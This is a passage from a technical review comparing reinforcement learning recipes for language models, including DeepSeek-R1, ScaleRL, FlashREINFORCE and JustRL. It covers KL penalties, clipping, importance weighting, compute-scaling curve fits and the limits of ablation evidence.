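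The table adds two recipes from American companies. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presents ScaleRL, developed mostly at Meta. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's method for asynchronous training with one attempt per prompt.

| Recipe | Year | Critic | KL penalty | Clipping or correction | Stated reason for a choice |
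|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | no | β = 0.001 | clipping, ε = 10 in the first stage | a low ε cuts off too many tokens |
| MiniMax-M1 | 2025 | no | none | capped weights | clipping removed rare but useful tokens |
| ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues) | 2025 | no | none | capped weights | higher scores and less sensitivity to the cap |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 2025 | no | yes, corrected estimator | clipping, plus a filter on negative responses | stability when a batch serves several updates |
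| *GLM-5*, reasoning | 2026 | no | none | clipping, plus a mismatch filter | faster improvement without the penalty |
| *GLM-5*, agents | 2026 | no | none in the objective | two-sided token filter | sampling weights change during an attempt |
| *Search More, Think Less* | 2026 | no | none in the description | importance weights for whole responses | mismatch between sampler and trainer |
| *Aryabhata 2* | 2026 | no | none | clipping with a wider upper bound | not enough memory for a reference model |
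| SAO, used for GLM-5.2 (Hou and colleagues) | 2026 | yes | none in the objective | two-sided token filter | groups must wait for their slowest attempt |
| FlashREINFORCE (Hu and colleagues) | 2026 | no | none | importance weights, plus a filter on whole attempts | old responses and no group to compare |

These are selected recipes, so the proportions don't show what most developers do. Mittal and colleagues, for example, list two large-scale recipes besides DeepSeek-R1 that train with a KL penalty.

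### The closest to plain REINFORCE

None of these recipes removes all three safeguards without a substitute. FlashREINFORCE comes closest. It collects one attempt at each of many prompts, subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward, makes one update and discards the batch. It uses no critic, reference model or clipping, but it still corrects for old data with an importance weight for each token and a filter that discards a whole attempt if the policy has changed too much since generating it.

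The filter uses the probability of each sampled token when the policy generated it, p, and its probability now, q. It averages

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

over the attempt and compares the result with a threshold. A token that has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes 0.020, while one that has risen from 0.010 to 0.012 contributes only 0.0002. Clipping treats these two changes alike because both ratios are 1.2.

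Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates on responses about four updates old. Its average score on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to use Python, on responses about eight updates old. At update 1,000, three versions of the method, including one without the filter, averaged between 64.0% and 66.5%. Importance weights were therefore enough to keep the larger model learning for 1,000 updates without any of PPO's safeguards.

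That may not have been long enough to reveal a problem. The small model's accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates without the filter but kept improving with it. A version that filtered individual tokens instead of whole attempts collapsed near update 1,200.

The VeXact runs with plain REINFORCE did without importance weights too, but they relied on fresh responses and specially matched software instead.

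### ScaleRL separates the ceiling from the speed

A short comparison can favour a method that learns quickly at first but stops improving early. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each run and estimated its final level separately from its speed. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and they fitted

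R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | C_mid, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch of 768 responses | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
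| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| 8 responses per prompt instead of 16 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |

According to the formula, the ordinary run has made 90% of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run only 37%. If both start from a pass rate of 0.40, the large-batch run doesn't overtake the ordinary one until about 30,000 GPU-hours, so a researcher who stopped at 8,000 would choose the wrong batch size for a long run.

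Khatri and colleagues first changed one part at a time in a version of GRPO with a wider upper clipping bound. Replacing clipping with CISPO's capped weights, or with GSPO's ratio for whole responses, raised the ceiling by a large margin. Computing the output layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. How they averaged the loss and whether they divided advantages by a standard deviation mainly affected speed.

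They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, almost none of the reversals changed the ceiling. Replacing capped weights with clipping left the ceiling about the same and only slowed learning (B = 1.77 instead of 2.01). The higher precision also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

The later runs are better evidence because they lasted about four times as long as the first comparisons. They suggest that clipping doesn't cap performance at a low level when the rest of the recipe is sound. Some of its apparent harm in the first experiments may have come from rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer, since Khatri and colleagues found that higher precision helped most with clipped losses.

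Capped weights are still easier to use. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results, whereas changing the upper clipping bound in DAPO's loss changed the performance ceiling. GSPO was also insensitive to its bounds once they were the right order of magnitude, but some of its runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one.

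Khatri and colleagues didn't test the KL penalty. They left it out from the start, in line with reports on MiniMax-M1 and on Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. ScaleRL therefore isn't independent evidence against the penalty, but it does show that training can remain stable for a long time without one. The longest run lasted 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours, and its loss was essentially REINFORCE with a group baseline and capped importance weights. This run is the strongest large-scale evidence in favour of the simpler methods.

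Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks. This weakens the argument that a KL penalty is needed to preserve entropy.

The estimated ceilings should be treated with caution. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, often beyond the budget of a typical run. Before then, a formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, fits about as well. Both formulas predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues did check their predictions by continuing the runs, and a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

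### JustRL

*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested a deliberately simple recipe on two 1.5-billion-parameter models that other teams had already trained to reason. The recipe used GRPO, which has no critic, with 8 responses per prompt, no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, and kept every setting fixed throughout. It was not plain REINFORCE, because it clipped the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 and made four updates per batch, which allowed the clipping to take effect.

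The first model's average over nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% in 4,380 steps. NVIDIA's prolonged training, which used a KL penalty and repeatedly replaced the reference model, brought the same starting model to 53.1%. The second model's average rose from 56.7% to 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for a method that gives the model partial solutions as hints.

NVIDIA's researchers argued that a model that already writes coherent reasoning benefits from keeping the KL penalty. JustRL is a good counterexample, because it started from the same model and trained without the penalty, and its entropy stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training. ScaleRL also started from a model fine-tuned on written reasoning. JustRL's 1.8-point lead over NVIDIA's model in mathematics doesn't show that its algorithm is better, because JustRL trained only on mathematics, while NVIDIA's model also learned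 to code and solve logic puzzles.

He et al. estimate that they used half as much compute as NVIDIA, but the estimate assumes that NVIDIA's filter discarded half of the sampled responses. Without that assumption, the two amounts are about equal.

Two additions made JustRL worse. A penalty on overlong responses, which *DAPO* had used successfully, lowered the AIME 2024 score from 55% to 50%, and entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding a more lenient answer checker alongside the penalty lowered the score further, to 45%. He and colleagues say they can't tell whether their settings, their data or their answer checker made the simple recipe work.

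### What a recipe can prove

Developers often don't test removing a safeguard from a recipe that works, so its use in a successful run doesn't prove that it was needed. A run that succeeds without the safeguard does prove that it was unnecessary, but only for that model, task and length of training.

The parts of a recipe also depend on one another. FlashREINFORCE subtracts the average reward of the whole batch and gives each attempt equal weight. If it gave each token equal weight instead, and half the attempts succeeded with 4,000 tokens each while the failures had 8,000, the failures would have twice as much total weight in the update as the successes. When Hu and colleagues switched to equal token weights, responses grew until 45% of them reached the length limit. Lite PPO improved base models by giving every token equal weight, but it subtracts a separate average for each prompt. Neither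 result shows which weighting is better in general.

Comparisons between recipes can also be unfair to the older one. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with a recipe labelled DeepSeek, which became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. This version used clipping at 0.2 and a GRPO loss with no KL term, both of which differ from DeepSeek-R1's reported settings. The instability is therefore evidence about ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty, but not about DeepSeek's actual recipe. Kaddour, by contrast, added a KL penalty to the GRPO baseline to make it stronger.

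SAO starts with an extensively pretrained critic that isn't public. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that a reproduction without this pretraining lagged far behind GRPO early in training. It eventually did better than GRPO on agent tasks but worse on single-turn reasoning. The benefit of bringing back a critic therefore depends partly on how much a developer can pretrain it.

Most ablations are single runs. Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times and concluded that ceiling differences below about 0.02 aren't meaningful. By that standard, their runs with 8, 24 and 32 responses per prompt, which had ceilings of 0.585, 0.590 and 0.595, are indistinguishable. They could not give a similar margin for B, although many of their conclusions about speed depend on it. A lead of one or two points in a study with one run per method is even weaker evidence.

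Many of the experiments also use closely related models. Both of JustRL's starting models, the models in the main FlashREINFORCE experiments and those in SAO's ablations all derive from Qwen. ScaleRL's use of Llama 4 Scout is a helpful exception because Qwen's mathematical pretraining is so strong.

Recipes usually report scores on the abilities they trained, which can miss side effects on behaviour the reward didn't measure. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports one such side effect. Training with GRPO improved a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages in mathematics, science and instruction following. But on questions that asked the model to extract answers from Indian-language texts, the share answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. In a separate experiment, a reward for using the right language corrected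 this.
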